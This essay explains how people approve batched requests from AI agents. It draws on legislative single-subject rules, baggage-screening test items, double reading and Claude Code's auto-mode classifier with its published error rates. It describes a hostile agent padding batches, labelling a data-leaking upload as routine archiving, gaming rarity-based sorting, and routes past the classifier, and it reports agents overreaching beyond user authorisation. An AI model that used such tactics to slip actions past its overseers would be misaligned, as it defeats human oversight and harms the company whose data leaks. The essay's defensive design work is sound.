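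The orator Cicero explained the ban in a speech of 57 BC, available in English on the website Attalus. He said people should not have to accept a measure they disliked, or refuse one they wanted, because somebody had put several measures to a single vote. His example was a law by his enemy Clodius that sold off the property of the king of Cyprus and also sent a group of exiles home to Byzantium. In Cicero's telling, Clodius defended combining them by saying the same man would carry out both tasks. Cicero answered that, by that reasoning, a law sending one man to Asia, Spain and Syria would count as a single matter. He was not neutral, since another of Clodius's laws had driven him into exile, but he was right that almost any two things have something in common.

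Clodius may also have evaded the ban by keeping two bills separate until the vote. The evidence is a garbled phrase in the manuscripts of Cicero's speech. Sanguinetti (2023), in *Pluribus de rebus uno sortitore legem ferre*, takes it to mean that Clodius correctly presented the bills separately, then had the assembly cast one vote on both. A developer who adds one "approve" button for a whole list of separate requests does much the same.

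In colonial America, the Privy Council in London reviewed the colonies' laws and cancelled improper ones. Colonial assemblies tried to get unlawful measures past the council by hiding them in lawful acts. In 1702, Queen Anne told Lord Cornbury of New Jersey to avoid mixing in one act "such things as have no proper relation" to each other. New Jersey put a similar rule in its constitution in 1844. Briffault (2019), in *The Single-Subject Rule*, counts 43 state constitutions that limit each legislative act to a single subject.

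Courts apply these rules against two practices. Logrolling combines measures that each have only minority support, so that their supporters together form a majority. Riding attaches an unpopular measure to a popular one, and is much closer to padding a batch. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* argues that riding is the greater threat, and that the public can follow a political compromise more easily when one act contains all of it. The accountant likewise needs to see the pieces of a split action side by side.

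The simplest way around a single-subject rule is a broad label. As a Montana court pointed out, a proposal to "improve Montana's government" could change almost every part of the state's constitution and still have one subject. In 2023, Nebraska's legislature put limits on abortion and limits on transgender care in one act, and a district court upheld it because both "relate to health care", according to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024).

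The rules don't seem to have worked well. Law360's *One-Subject Rule Strategy Can Defeat Dangerous State Laws* cites a 2015 nationwide study which found that most states had given their rules little weight. Some courts do enforce the rule strictly against ballot initiatives, which are laws that citizens propose and vote on. Marshfield reports that the best predictor of the ruling in those cases is whether the judge likes the policy. Although Marshfield is arguing against strict enforcement, it's clear that nobody has defined "subject" in a way that two judges would apply alike. "Archiving" is a similarly ill-defined category for the accountant's requests.

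Marshfield also read the records of 63 debates at state constitutional conventions. They suggest that the states were mainly worried about laws that benefited one person, company or town, such as those granting divorces or company charters, because legislators traded votes on them. Marshfield wants courts to be lenient with general policies and strict with private benefits. By that standard, a payment or an upload deserves more suspicion than a rename, because it gives something to a particular outsider.

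### Approving a whole list

Town councils and company boards often use a consent calendar, a list of routine items that they approve with one vote and no debate. Any member can remove an item from the list for separate discussion. Unlike the accountant with the "Approve all" button, a member who doubts one item doesn't have to hold up the others. But this works only if somebody reads the list before the meeting, and whoever writes the agenda can give a controversial contract a dull title.

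The US Senate used to have a similar safeguard. It could confirm lower-level nominees quickly by unanimous consent, so one objection could force a separate vote. Democrats refused consent for all of President Trump's civilian nominees in his second term. In September 2025, Republicans changed the rules so that a simple majority could confirm a whole list. Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees* (2025) reports that the change excludes Cabinet members and judges but sets no limit on the length of a list. A Democratic senator's similar plan from 2023 would have allowed only ten names.

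The first list had 48 names. In October 2025, senators confirmed 107 people in one 50-47 vote (The Washington Times, 2025). By May 2026, the total was 301, more than 60% of the civilian nominees confirmed in Trump's second term, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Once Again Overcome Democrats' Nominations Blockade* (2026). A fifth list of 74 names followed in July.

A senator who thinks one of 107 nominees is unfit has to weigh that person against the other 106, and the vote doesn't record anyone's view of a particular nominee. News From The States' *Big batch of Trump nominees moves through US Senate* quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calling this a rubber stamp. The Republican leader, John Thune, replied that all of the first 48 nominees had bipartisan support in committee.

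Thune's defence is reasonable if the committees do their work. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) notes that the change leaves committee vetting as it was, so senators still examine nominees before voting on the list. Similarly, a batch of payments that a colleague has already compared with the purchase orders is much safer than one nobody has examined. Brookings also recommends cutting the number of jobs that need confirmation. For the accountant's company, that would mean no longer asking her about renames.

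Europe's General Data Protection Regulation takes another approach. A company that asks for consent inside a longer document must make the request clearly distinguishable from everything else. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate. These rules should stop a company from hiding a data clause among fifty others, but a website can still put "accept all" on the first screen and the separate choices one click further in. In the German cookie experiment described earlier, visitors accepted more tracking when they had a single yes-or-no choice. So an approver should be able to remove one item from a batch about as easily as she can approve the whole batch, and without delaying the other items.

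### How current products ask

Most approval prompts for AI agents have the opposite problem, because each covers one small action and explains little. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent works, mostly for each command or call. The only system they found that lets a person approve several related operations in one decision was a research system.

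| Product | What the person approves | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Actions | Each call to an outside service | A bare question, with no context |
| Manus | Each terminal command | Very little, by default |
| Claude Code | Each shell command | The text of the command |
| Claude Code | Each file edit | The exact changes to the file |
| Devin | The plan, then the finished code | A summary of the plan, then the exact changes |

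File edits and plans therefore get the most informative displays, while the most common prompt is a raw command on a single line. Such prompts contributed to some of the 290 file mishaps described earlier, because people often can't tell from a command's text what it will do.

"Always allow" rules are open-ended batches too. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let people narrow such permissions after granting them, but they relied on public documentation and may have missed features. Some of these designs have probably changed since April.

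### Who sorts the requests

The approver's own system should put the batches together, because a hostile agent that does it can add as many renames as it likes to the list that contains the upload. When the approver's system does it, the agent can still submit a thousand renames, but they go into a batch of renames, separate from the upload.

The company has to build and maintain that software, and the software may separate requests that belong together because it may lack information the agent has, such as the fact that a rename, a payment and an archive operation all concern the same invoice. A sensible compromise is to let the agent suggest links between requests, and to show those links as the agent's own account, but not to let them determine which requests a single click approves.

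The software should also sort actions by what they do, not by what the agent calls them. Matching the text of commands is a poor way to do this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that filters that match command text contributed to 52 of the 290 mishaps. Many commands can delete a file, so blocking one leaves the others available, and a harmless-looking command can do very different things depending on its settings.

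Software can directly observe an agent's effects on files. YoloFS, a research file system, keeps the agent's changes in a separate area where the agent can keep working with them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent created, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept its own changes or alter its own permissions.

The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 commands that secretly did damage, such as a formatting script that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 cases. With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command, and it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. For example, when a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent assumed this was part of deploying. The changes were still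 waiting for the user's decision, but no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the damage.

Sorting by effect is harder when an action goes through an outside service. YoloFS can hold back a change to a file on the user's computer, but a company can't run a bank transfer in a separate area to see what happens. The software has to work out the effect from details such as the recipient's account number, which requires a reliable record of who owns each account.

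### What to keep out, and how much to let in

An approver should decide separately on any action that nobody can undo or that sends something outside the company. A carelessly approved batch of renames takes an hour to fix, but if the batch contains the upload, the contracts are leaked for good. Republicans applied similar reasoning when they left judges, who serve for life, out of the Senate's lists. YoloFS likewise lets users review file changes together at the end, but prompts them immediately when an agent tries to read a protected file, such as a password key, because reading it can't be undone.

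The drawback is more individual prompts. All forty payments leave the company, so the accountant has to decide on each one, and by the thirtieth she may be clicking out of habit. She can at least make the decisions in one table, as long as each row has its own button and there is no button for the whole table. The radiologists who read mammograms in batches worked in much the same way.

Designers can avoid some approval prompts by deciding the clearest cases in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends only the rest to a person. Because the gate checks the forbidden list first, a broad rule that allows file copying can't override a narrow one that forbids copying contracts to outside accounts.

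Batches also need a maximum size, to limit the harm a single click can do and to keep the batch short enough to read. There is no obvious right number, but the approver's available time sets an upper bound. If she needs five seconds to understand an item and will spend about a minute on a batch, more than twelve items is too many for her to read.

A limit on batch size doesn't reduce the total padding. An agent that submits 1,000 renames under a limit of twenty produces fifty batches, and the accountant may approve the last forty without looking. If that happens often, the company should ask whether she needs to see renames at all, or have software check them.

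### What the approver sees

Within a batch, the software should put the items that differ most from the rest at the top, because people often stop searching before the end of a list. It could count how often the company has used each destination, supplier or file type over the past year, and list the rarest first. But rare items are usually harmless, so new suppliers and new kinds of report will keep appearing at the top, and the accountant will get used to approving those too.

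The screen should also state the net effect of the whole batch. "Renames 20 files in the invoice folder and changes nothing else" is easier to check than a list of 20 renames. In the interface experiment described earlier, people who were shown the combined effect approved the fewest unsafe requests. The YoloFS paper gives an example in which six operations on a folder amount to moving the folder, deleting one file and changing another.

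But a net effect can hide harm done along the way. If an agent shares a folder with an outsider at noon and withdraws access at one o'clock, the net effect on permissions is zero, although the outsider has had an hour to copy everything. Reading a secret file also has no net effect. YoloFS addresses part of this problem by listing the protected files that an agent tried to open next to the changes it made. An approval screen for the accountant would also need to list everything that left the company, even if the agent later reversed the step.

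### What an approval covers

An approval should apply only to the action the approver saw. Otherwise, the agent could show the accountant a payment of 900 and then change the amount, or replace the contents of a file after she has agreed to send it.

Software can prevent this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. When the request appears on her screen, the software calculates the code from all the details that matter, such as the amount, the bank account and the contents of any attachment. It stores the code with her approval and calculates it again just before the action runs. If even one digit of the amount has changed, the codes won't match, and the software stops the action and asks her again. The approval should also work only once and expire soon, unlike the signed transactions at Drift, which the thieves could use whenever they liked.

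Arizona's constitution has a comparable rule for citizens' initiatives. If an initiative contains a subject that its title doesn't mention, that part is void and the rest stands. If approvals followed this rule, anything the screen didn't show would remain unapproved, even if it arrived in the same request.

Exact approvals are inconvenient when harmless details change. An agent that retries a failed command may add a line to it, and a new prompt for each version would tire the user. The YoloFS paper describes how the coding agent Codex wraps even a simple text replacement in several lines of checks. Codex's "don't ask again" option then covers either every edit of that kind or one long command that will never occur again. It makes more sense to calculate the code from a command's effect (which file, which contents, which recipient) than from its wording.

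This protection works only if the screen shows the approver the actual request. The signatures at Bybit applied to one exact transaction, but the signers had seen a different one. The software that displays the request must therefore use the same data as the software that calculates the code, though an attacker who controls both can still deceive the approver.

Finally, the company should delay an approved action or make it reversible where it can. YoloFS does this for files by changing nothing permanently until the user accepts. The Romans had a delay before the vote, which gave citizens three market days to read a bill. A delay after approval, like the one Drift announced, gives people time to catch a mistake, but it also holds up legitimate actions, such as payments to suppliers.

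These rules don't have to produce more interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of tasks. However, a program stood in for the user, and the count covers only permission requests. The result therefore doesn't show how much attention people need for the review at the end, or how well they do it.

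### The accountant's new list

Suppose the accountant's company adopts these rules and limits each batch to twenty items. The agent submits the same 100 operations, including three payments to new suppliers.

| Order on the screen | Requests | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of customer contracts to an outside account | 1 | 1 |
| Payments to new suppliers | 3 | 3 |
| Payments to known suppliers | 37 | 37 |
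| Scanned invoices to rename | 20 | 1 |
| Invoices to sort into supplier folders | 20 | 1 |
| Old reports to archive | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 44 |

The upload now comes first, on its own screen. The screen shows a description that the software wrote after looking up the destination: the upload would copy the customer contracts to a storage account that the company doesn't own and has never used, and nobody could undo it. The agent's own description, "archive supplier documents", appears underneath as its stated reason, and the mismatch is a further warning.

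The payments come next, in one table with a button for each row. The table shows whether the bank account matches the company's records and how the amount compares with the supplier's usual bill. The 59 remaining file operations form three batches, each with a sentence stating its net effect and a full list below. The accountant can remove any item with one click, and the company can reverse any of these operations for thirty days.

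If she spends a minute on the upload, ten seconds on each payment and a minute on each batch of files, she needs about 11 minutes, compared with 50 minutes when she read every item for thirty seconds. Most of the 11 minutes goes on payments. The company could save time by holding payments to known suppliers until the next morning and letting her approve them in two batches, which would reduce the 44 decisions to nine. But she could then release up to twenty payments with one careless click, and the company would be relying on somebody to notice the mistake overnight.

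The new screen doesn't guarantee that she refuses the upload. More than 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that had its own prompt. Unlike theirs, her prompt comes first, looks different from the others and explains the harm in plain words. Each of these should help, but nobody has tested the combination. If the company never has a good reason to send customer contracts to an unknown account, it would do better to forbid the action than to rely on her to refuse it.

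### How a hostile requester could respond

A requester who knows unusual items go to the top has a reason to make the harmful one look routine. Suppose the company has recorded 1,000 file operations, none involving the outside account. The harmful upload would stand out. But if the agent first sends fifty harmless files to that account, about one operation in 21 involves it, and the software may no longer treat the upload as rare.

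For this reason, the rule about outward-facing actions shouldn't depend on how rare they are. If every copy to an outside account needs its own decision, the agent has to get fifty approvals before it tries the upload, and each one gives the accountant a chance to ask what the account is for. But fifty approvals would also get her used to the account's name. The software can counter this by showing who owns the account, even when the account is familiar, and by counting only approvals that somebody has since reviewed.

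Putting odd items first may also lead her to assume the rest are safe. The last section's argument for sometimes checking items that look harmless applies here too.

The more serious objection is that the software can misjudge an item's effect. If it mistakes the upload for an internal copy, it will put the upload in a batch of archive operations, under a reassuring sentence about the batch's net effect. The accountant may then read the batch less carefully than she would have read the original list of 100.

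With the last section's invented figures, sorting still works better than skimming if the software gives the upload its own prompt more than about 18% of the time. If it does so 95% of the time, and the accountant has a 78% chance of recognising the upload in its own prompt, her overall chance of catching it is 74% (0.95 × 0.78), even if she never catches it in a batch.

That standard is harder to meet than it looks, because the 95% has to hold for requests that an attacker has chosen. Software that classifies 95% of last year's requests correctly may always fail on one route, such as a copy to an internal folder that an outside consultant can open. An attacker who finds that route will use it every time. Before relying on the sorting, the company should list every way a file can leave and check that the software recognises each one.

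## Test items and second reviewers

If the accountant has approved the last 2,000 requests she received, her employer can't tell from the log whether she read them, since all 2,000 may have been harmless. One way to find out is to add a seeded test item, a request the employer knows is harmful, and see whether she refuses it. Test items may also improve her work, because people are more likely to notice what they are looking for when it turns up more often.

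The company could instead have a second person read the same requests. Both measures take staff time, so the company may have to choose between them.

### False threats in real bags

Many airports test their baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Under European rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

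Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats that software projected into X-ray images, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* They probably catch fewer real threats, because many of the fakes look wrong. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in a tray but only 8% of those showing bags. In some of the unrealistic images, a weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the weapon was somewhere no terrorist would put it, like a gun on top of a small purse.

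An accountant could also learn to recognise fake requests. A request to send files to an account called "test-external-01" would be a poor test because the name gives it away. A better test would copy a real request and change only the detail that makes it harmful, such as the destination.

Scores from a few seeds are also imprecise. If the accountant catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval). If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. At one seed a week, reviewing 100 would take her about two years.

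The results are useful only if somebody collects them. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, found that in every year it examined, airports had failed to send threat projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing results limited what the government could learn about training.

### Seeds help with what they resemble

Detection reportedly improved at airports that adopted threat projection compared with those that didn't, but US performance data are secret. The best public evidence comes from the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether seeds help people find rare targets.

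In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student worked through 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In another session, they did the same task with 50 extra displays, and the screen showed the right answer after each extra one. For about half of the students, all 50 extra displays contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. The other students got the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

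The second experiment, with 160 people, had two possible targets, a T and an O. When every seed contained the same letter, people got much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests this is because the seeds mainly changed where people looked. The 32 participants found 75.6% of the real targets with seeds and 68.0% without. In both cases they looked at about the same number of letters before giving up, but with seeds they looked first at letters that resembled the more common seed.

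In the fourth experiment, 81 people got 80% of their seeds with one letter and 20% with the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the less common one, though the second increase could easily be chance. Seeds helped with the common letter even when participants got no feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the target more often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a person who misses a seed and isn't told about it hasn't seen the target at all.

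This is a serious limitation when the requester is hostile. If the company's seeds are all duplicate invoices and payments to unknown suppliers, the accountant will get better at spotting those, and an attacker can use a file upload instead. An accountant who has learned to check payments first might also have less attention left for file operations, though the experiments don't show that seeds make people worse at finding other targets.

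A seeded test item doesn't have to match the real harm exactly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier work in which people got better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make people more alert to weapons in general, but Becker and colleagues say this still needs testing.

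The company could therefore write its seeds around consequences, such as data leaving the company or an outsider gaining access, and vary how each one happens. It should keep the list secret and regularly ask someone who hasn't seen it to write new seeds. The drawback is that each kind of harm then gets a smaller share of the seeds, and in the experiments the benefit grew with that share.

The experiments also used many seeds. Adding fifty to 250 real displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. If the accountant's company added ten seeds to her 100 requests, the harmful share would rise from 1% to 10%. The earlier formula predicts that an approver with a sensitivity of 2 who wants to make as few errors as possible would then catch 46% of the harmful requests instead of 10%, and refuse 1.8% of the harmless ones instead of 0.05%. But she would have 10% more requests to read every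 month, and people adjust less than the formula predicts. One seed a month would barely change how often she sees a harmful request, though it might remind her that somebody is checking.

### When harmful items are hard to recognise

False alarms were very rare in all four experiments, but Becker and colleagues note that harder searches could produce more. Chen and Howe used a harder task and compared seeding with a second reader. Their participants, mostly students, searched simulated mammograms, 4% of which contained a target.

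Under the double-reading plan, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, only one person read each image at first. The time saved went to catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. Adding them raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Other people then reviewed any real image that the first reader had flagged. Chen and Howe told participants about the catch trials, because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists about them.

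When the targets were blurred discs that looked like tumours, people caught more of them with catch trials than with double reading. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better at telling targets from harmless spots. An easier version with letters gave weak evidence of an improvement. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either plan.

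This suggests improving the accountant's screen before adding seeds. If the screen shows plainly that the contracts would leave the company, seeds could help her notice that line. But if her only clue is an odd account name, they may just make her refuse more requests with odd names.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested seeds outside the laboratory, on an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants were asked to identify blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. A third of the images were seeds, which had known answers, and participants got feedback and prizes based on those alone. The rest were the real work, and 20% of them showed a blast in every condition. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the seeds, and whether people gave a yes-or-no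 answer or a probability.

When 20% of the known images were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other images. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, the same trade-off as with the blurred discs.

Asking for probabilities helped when the researchers combined answers from nine people. Suppose five people think an image is 40% likely to show a blast and four think it is 90% likely. A yes-or-no vote goes 5–4 against, but the average probability is 62%. When 20% of the known images showed blasts, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of blasts, and averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer.

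Epping and colleagues then used the known images to correct the probabilities. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the correction is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the known answers. A positive β raises every estimate, which helps if people tend to underrate a rare danger. Correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse, with individuals' miss rate at about 60%. But when the researchers also corrected the group's average, the miss rate fell to about 9% and the false alarm rate to about 3%.

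That result is impressive for people without expert training, but few companies can have nine people read each request. The correction also assumes that reviewers underrate new dangers about as much as they underrated the known ones, which may not be true if an attacker invents an unfamiliar kind of harm.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Adding reviewers can cause a company to miss more harmful actions if it decides by majority vote. In an earlier laboratory study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students classified blood cells, only 10% of which were blasts. Individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more.

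The arithmetic is simple for three reviewers. Suppose each has a probability p = 0.489 of catching a harmful request, independently of the others. A majority catches it if all three do, or if exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.117 + 0.367 ≈ 0.48

The majority therefore misses about 52% of the harmful requests, slightly more than one person does. A majority vote amplifies whatever people usually do, so it helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the harmful requests. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If three such people voted independently, the majority would miss about 95%.

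If any one reviewer can refuse a request, a harmful one gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.511³ ≈ 13% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, an invented figure.

| Who must refuse to stop a request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 51% | 5% |
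| At least two of three | 52% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 13% | 14% |
| All three | 88% | 0.01% |

With the veto rule, about 14 of the accountant's 99 harmless operations would come back for somebody to sort through, instead of five.

A single reviewer could also reach a 14% false alarm rate by lowering her own threshold. In the signal detection model, she would then miss about 29% of the harmful requests, more than twice as many as three independent reviewers who can each veto a request. The extra reviewers therefore add information as well as making the process more cautious.

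A company that requires two signatures already has a veto rule, since either person can refuse to sign. If it sends disagreements to a third person, the rule becomes a majority vote. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because the third person knows the request is disputed. With the figures above and one harmful request in 100, about 5% of disputed requests would be harmful, compared with 1% of all requests.

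### Why reviewers miss the same items

The 13% depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues tested something close to this by showing people the same displays twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024). In one condition, people missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second. If the errors had been independent, people would have missed about 15% of the targets both times (0.41 × 0.36), but they missed 20%. Most of the errors were still random, and the second look found about half of the targets missed the first time.

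The targets in that experiment were clearly visible. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, reports that people missed a target on both viewings 4.8% of the time when displays had two clear targets, and 17.8% of the time when one of the two was faint.

A well-disguised request is like the faint target. Suppose nobody can recognise 30% of harmful requests, and each reviewer independently misses about 30% of the others. One reviewer then misses 51% of harmful requests. Three reviewers who can each veto a request miss about 32%, rather than the 13% they would miss if all their errors were independent. Adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 30%, and if an attacker finds a disguise that works on everyone, the reviewers will catch none of the requests that use it.

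Reviewers can also share an expectation that nothing is wrong, or see the same false screen, as the signers at Bybit did. They might read less carefully because a colleague is reading too, although Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips (2021), in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found no sign of this in response times. People who knew that a partner would read the same mammograms took about as long as people reading alone.

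In that study, pairs searched 1,000 mammograms with 20 added tumours. When they worked in separate rooms and either partner could raise the alarm, no pair missed any tumour after correcting slips of the finger. The improvement came from a lower threshold for raising the alarm. Partners who sat together and had to agree also missed fewer tumours than single readers, and were better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. But the tumours were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, and evidence from real clinics is mixed. An older combined analysis found that double reading detected more cancers with fewer false alarms, while several later studies found little benefit.

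A second reviewer is more useful if she looks for something different from the first. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for one type than when everyone searched for every type. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* says baggage screeners face the same difficulty, because people who search for two colours at once waste time on objects of neither colour. The accountant could check the payments while a colleague checks only whether any data leave the company. If the second reviewer also got her information from a different system, one false description would be less likely to deceive them both.

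### Rotation and audits of long runs

A company could have a different person handle the finance agent's requests each week. It could also audit anyone who has approved a long run of requests without refusing one. Nobody appears to have tested either idea on people who approve agents' requests.

One good reason to rotate reviewers is that a hostile agent can learn one person's habits, such as which descriptions she never questions. Preventing tiredness within a session is a weaker reason, because the mammography evidence gives it little support. Kunar and colleagues had pairs read 1,000 images over about two hours, and it made no difference whether both partners read them in the same order. Rotation also brings in newcomers who know the suppliers less well, and frequent changes make it harder to notice an act split over several weeks.

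When harmful requests are rare, a long run of approvals shows little about whether the reviewer is reading carefully, unless the run includes seeds. Suppose an accountant approved all four seeds in a run of 200 requests. Someone who catches 80% of seeds would miss all four about once in 600 runs (0.2⁴), while someone who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would do so more than half of the time. The auditor should then reread the real requests from that run, because the accountant may have approved those without reading them too.

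### The cost of deceiving staff

A seed must do no harm if the accountant approves it, so the software that adds the seeds should belong to the company and stay out of the agent's reach. It should also notify the accountant immediately when she has refused a seed. If she refuses a request and no notice appears, she knows the request was real and can alert the security team. Without these notices, she might assume that a real attack was another test.

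Seeding involves some deception, but the company can tell approvers that there will be false requests, roughly how many, and what happens to the scores. It can keep only the timing and content secret. The catch trials made people more willing to report a target even though Chen and Howe had told them about the fakes.

False feedback is harder to defend. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. This feedback made them report more targets. An employer could do the same, but the accountant would be basing decisions on lies about her own work, and she would have little reason to trust her scores once she found out.

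How a company uses the scores may matter more to staff than the seeds themselves. Baggage screeners have said that threat projection makes the job more engaging. But if the accountant can lose her job over missed seeds, she has a strong reason to refuse anything slightly odd, so a fair score has to include her false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues argue that even skilled radiologists overlook things in plain sight, often because of "normal blindness" rather than negligence. A single missed seed is therefore a poor reason to discipline anyone.

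Epping and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for training and measurement, with a large share of harmful items in the training set and a realistic share in the measurement set. If the accountant's company measures her during a month with many seeds and then removes them, her score will probably overstate how many harmful requests she catches afterwards.

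## Automated reviewers before or instead of a person

A second reviewer can be automated. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews most actions instead of the user, and Anthropic has described in detail how the mode works and how often it fails.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation sets out a fixed order of steps. The first step that settles the matter ends the process.

1. **Fixed rules.** The software looks for a rule that allows the action, forbids it or sends it to the user.
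2. **Routine actions.** If no rule applies, the software lets through actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to a separate model, the classifier. It gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter blocks the action, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

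If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way, and after repeated refusals the software asks the user.

Under these rules, the accountant's agent could rename invoices in its own folder without any check, but the upload would go to the classifier because it sends files elsewhere. By default, the classifier treats only the current project as trusted, and the company can add its own storage accounts to the list. Anthropic has since put leaks of private data among the actions the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request.

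The classifier also has to check whether the user authorised the action, since being useful for the task isn't enough. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

### What the classifier doesn't read

Before the classifier runs, the software removes the agent's own messages and its tool results, leaving mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic's reasons are that an agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad action, and that a file or web page could contain planted instructions.

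Anthropic also tried other versions of the classifier. One that was given the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. One that was given only the actions missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier can't check where a detail came from because it doesn't see tool results. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether an earlier search showed that the job belonged to the user.

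An agent can also join several commands in one line. The classifier treats the whole line as one action, because the harm may come from the combination. Likewise, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does.

Reviewing a chain of actions together helps catch a harmful action split into steps, but a long chain can also hide a harmful action, as a batch of requests can. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the classifier reviews a piece of code once and doesn't review each tool call inside it. The protection then depends on how well the classifier spots a harmful step in a long request.

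### The error rates Anthropic reports

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages. It measured them on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
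| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also releases about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. In the terms of signal detection theory, sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, while the criterion moves toward approval. (This treats the employees' actions and the 52 overreaching ones as a single test, so it is only approximate.)

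With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test couldn't include overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

In August, Anthropic reported how the classifier did on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers. It blocked 937 of them (89%), compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

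| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, the total stopped would have risen only from the classifier's 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when at their usual rate they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less dangerous. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either in this test.

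Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

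Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Codex Auto-review

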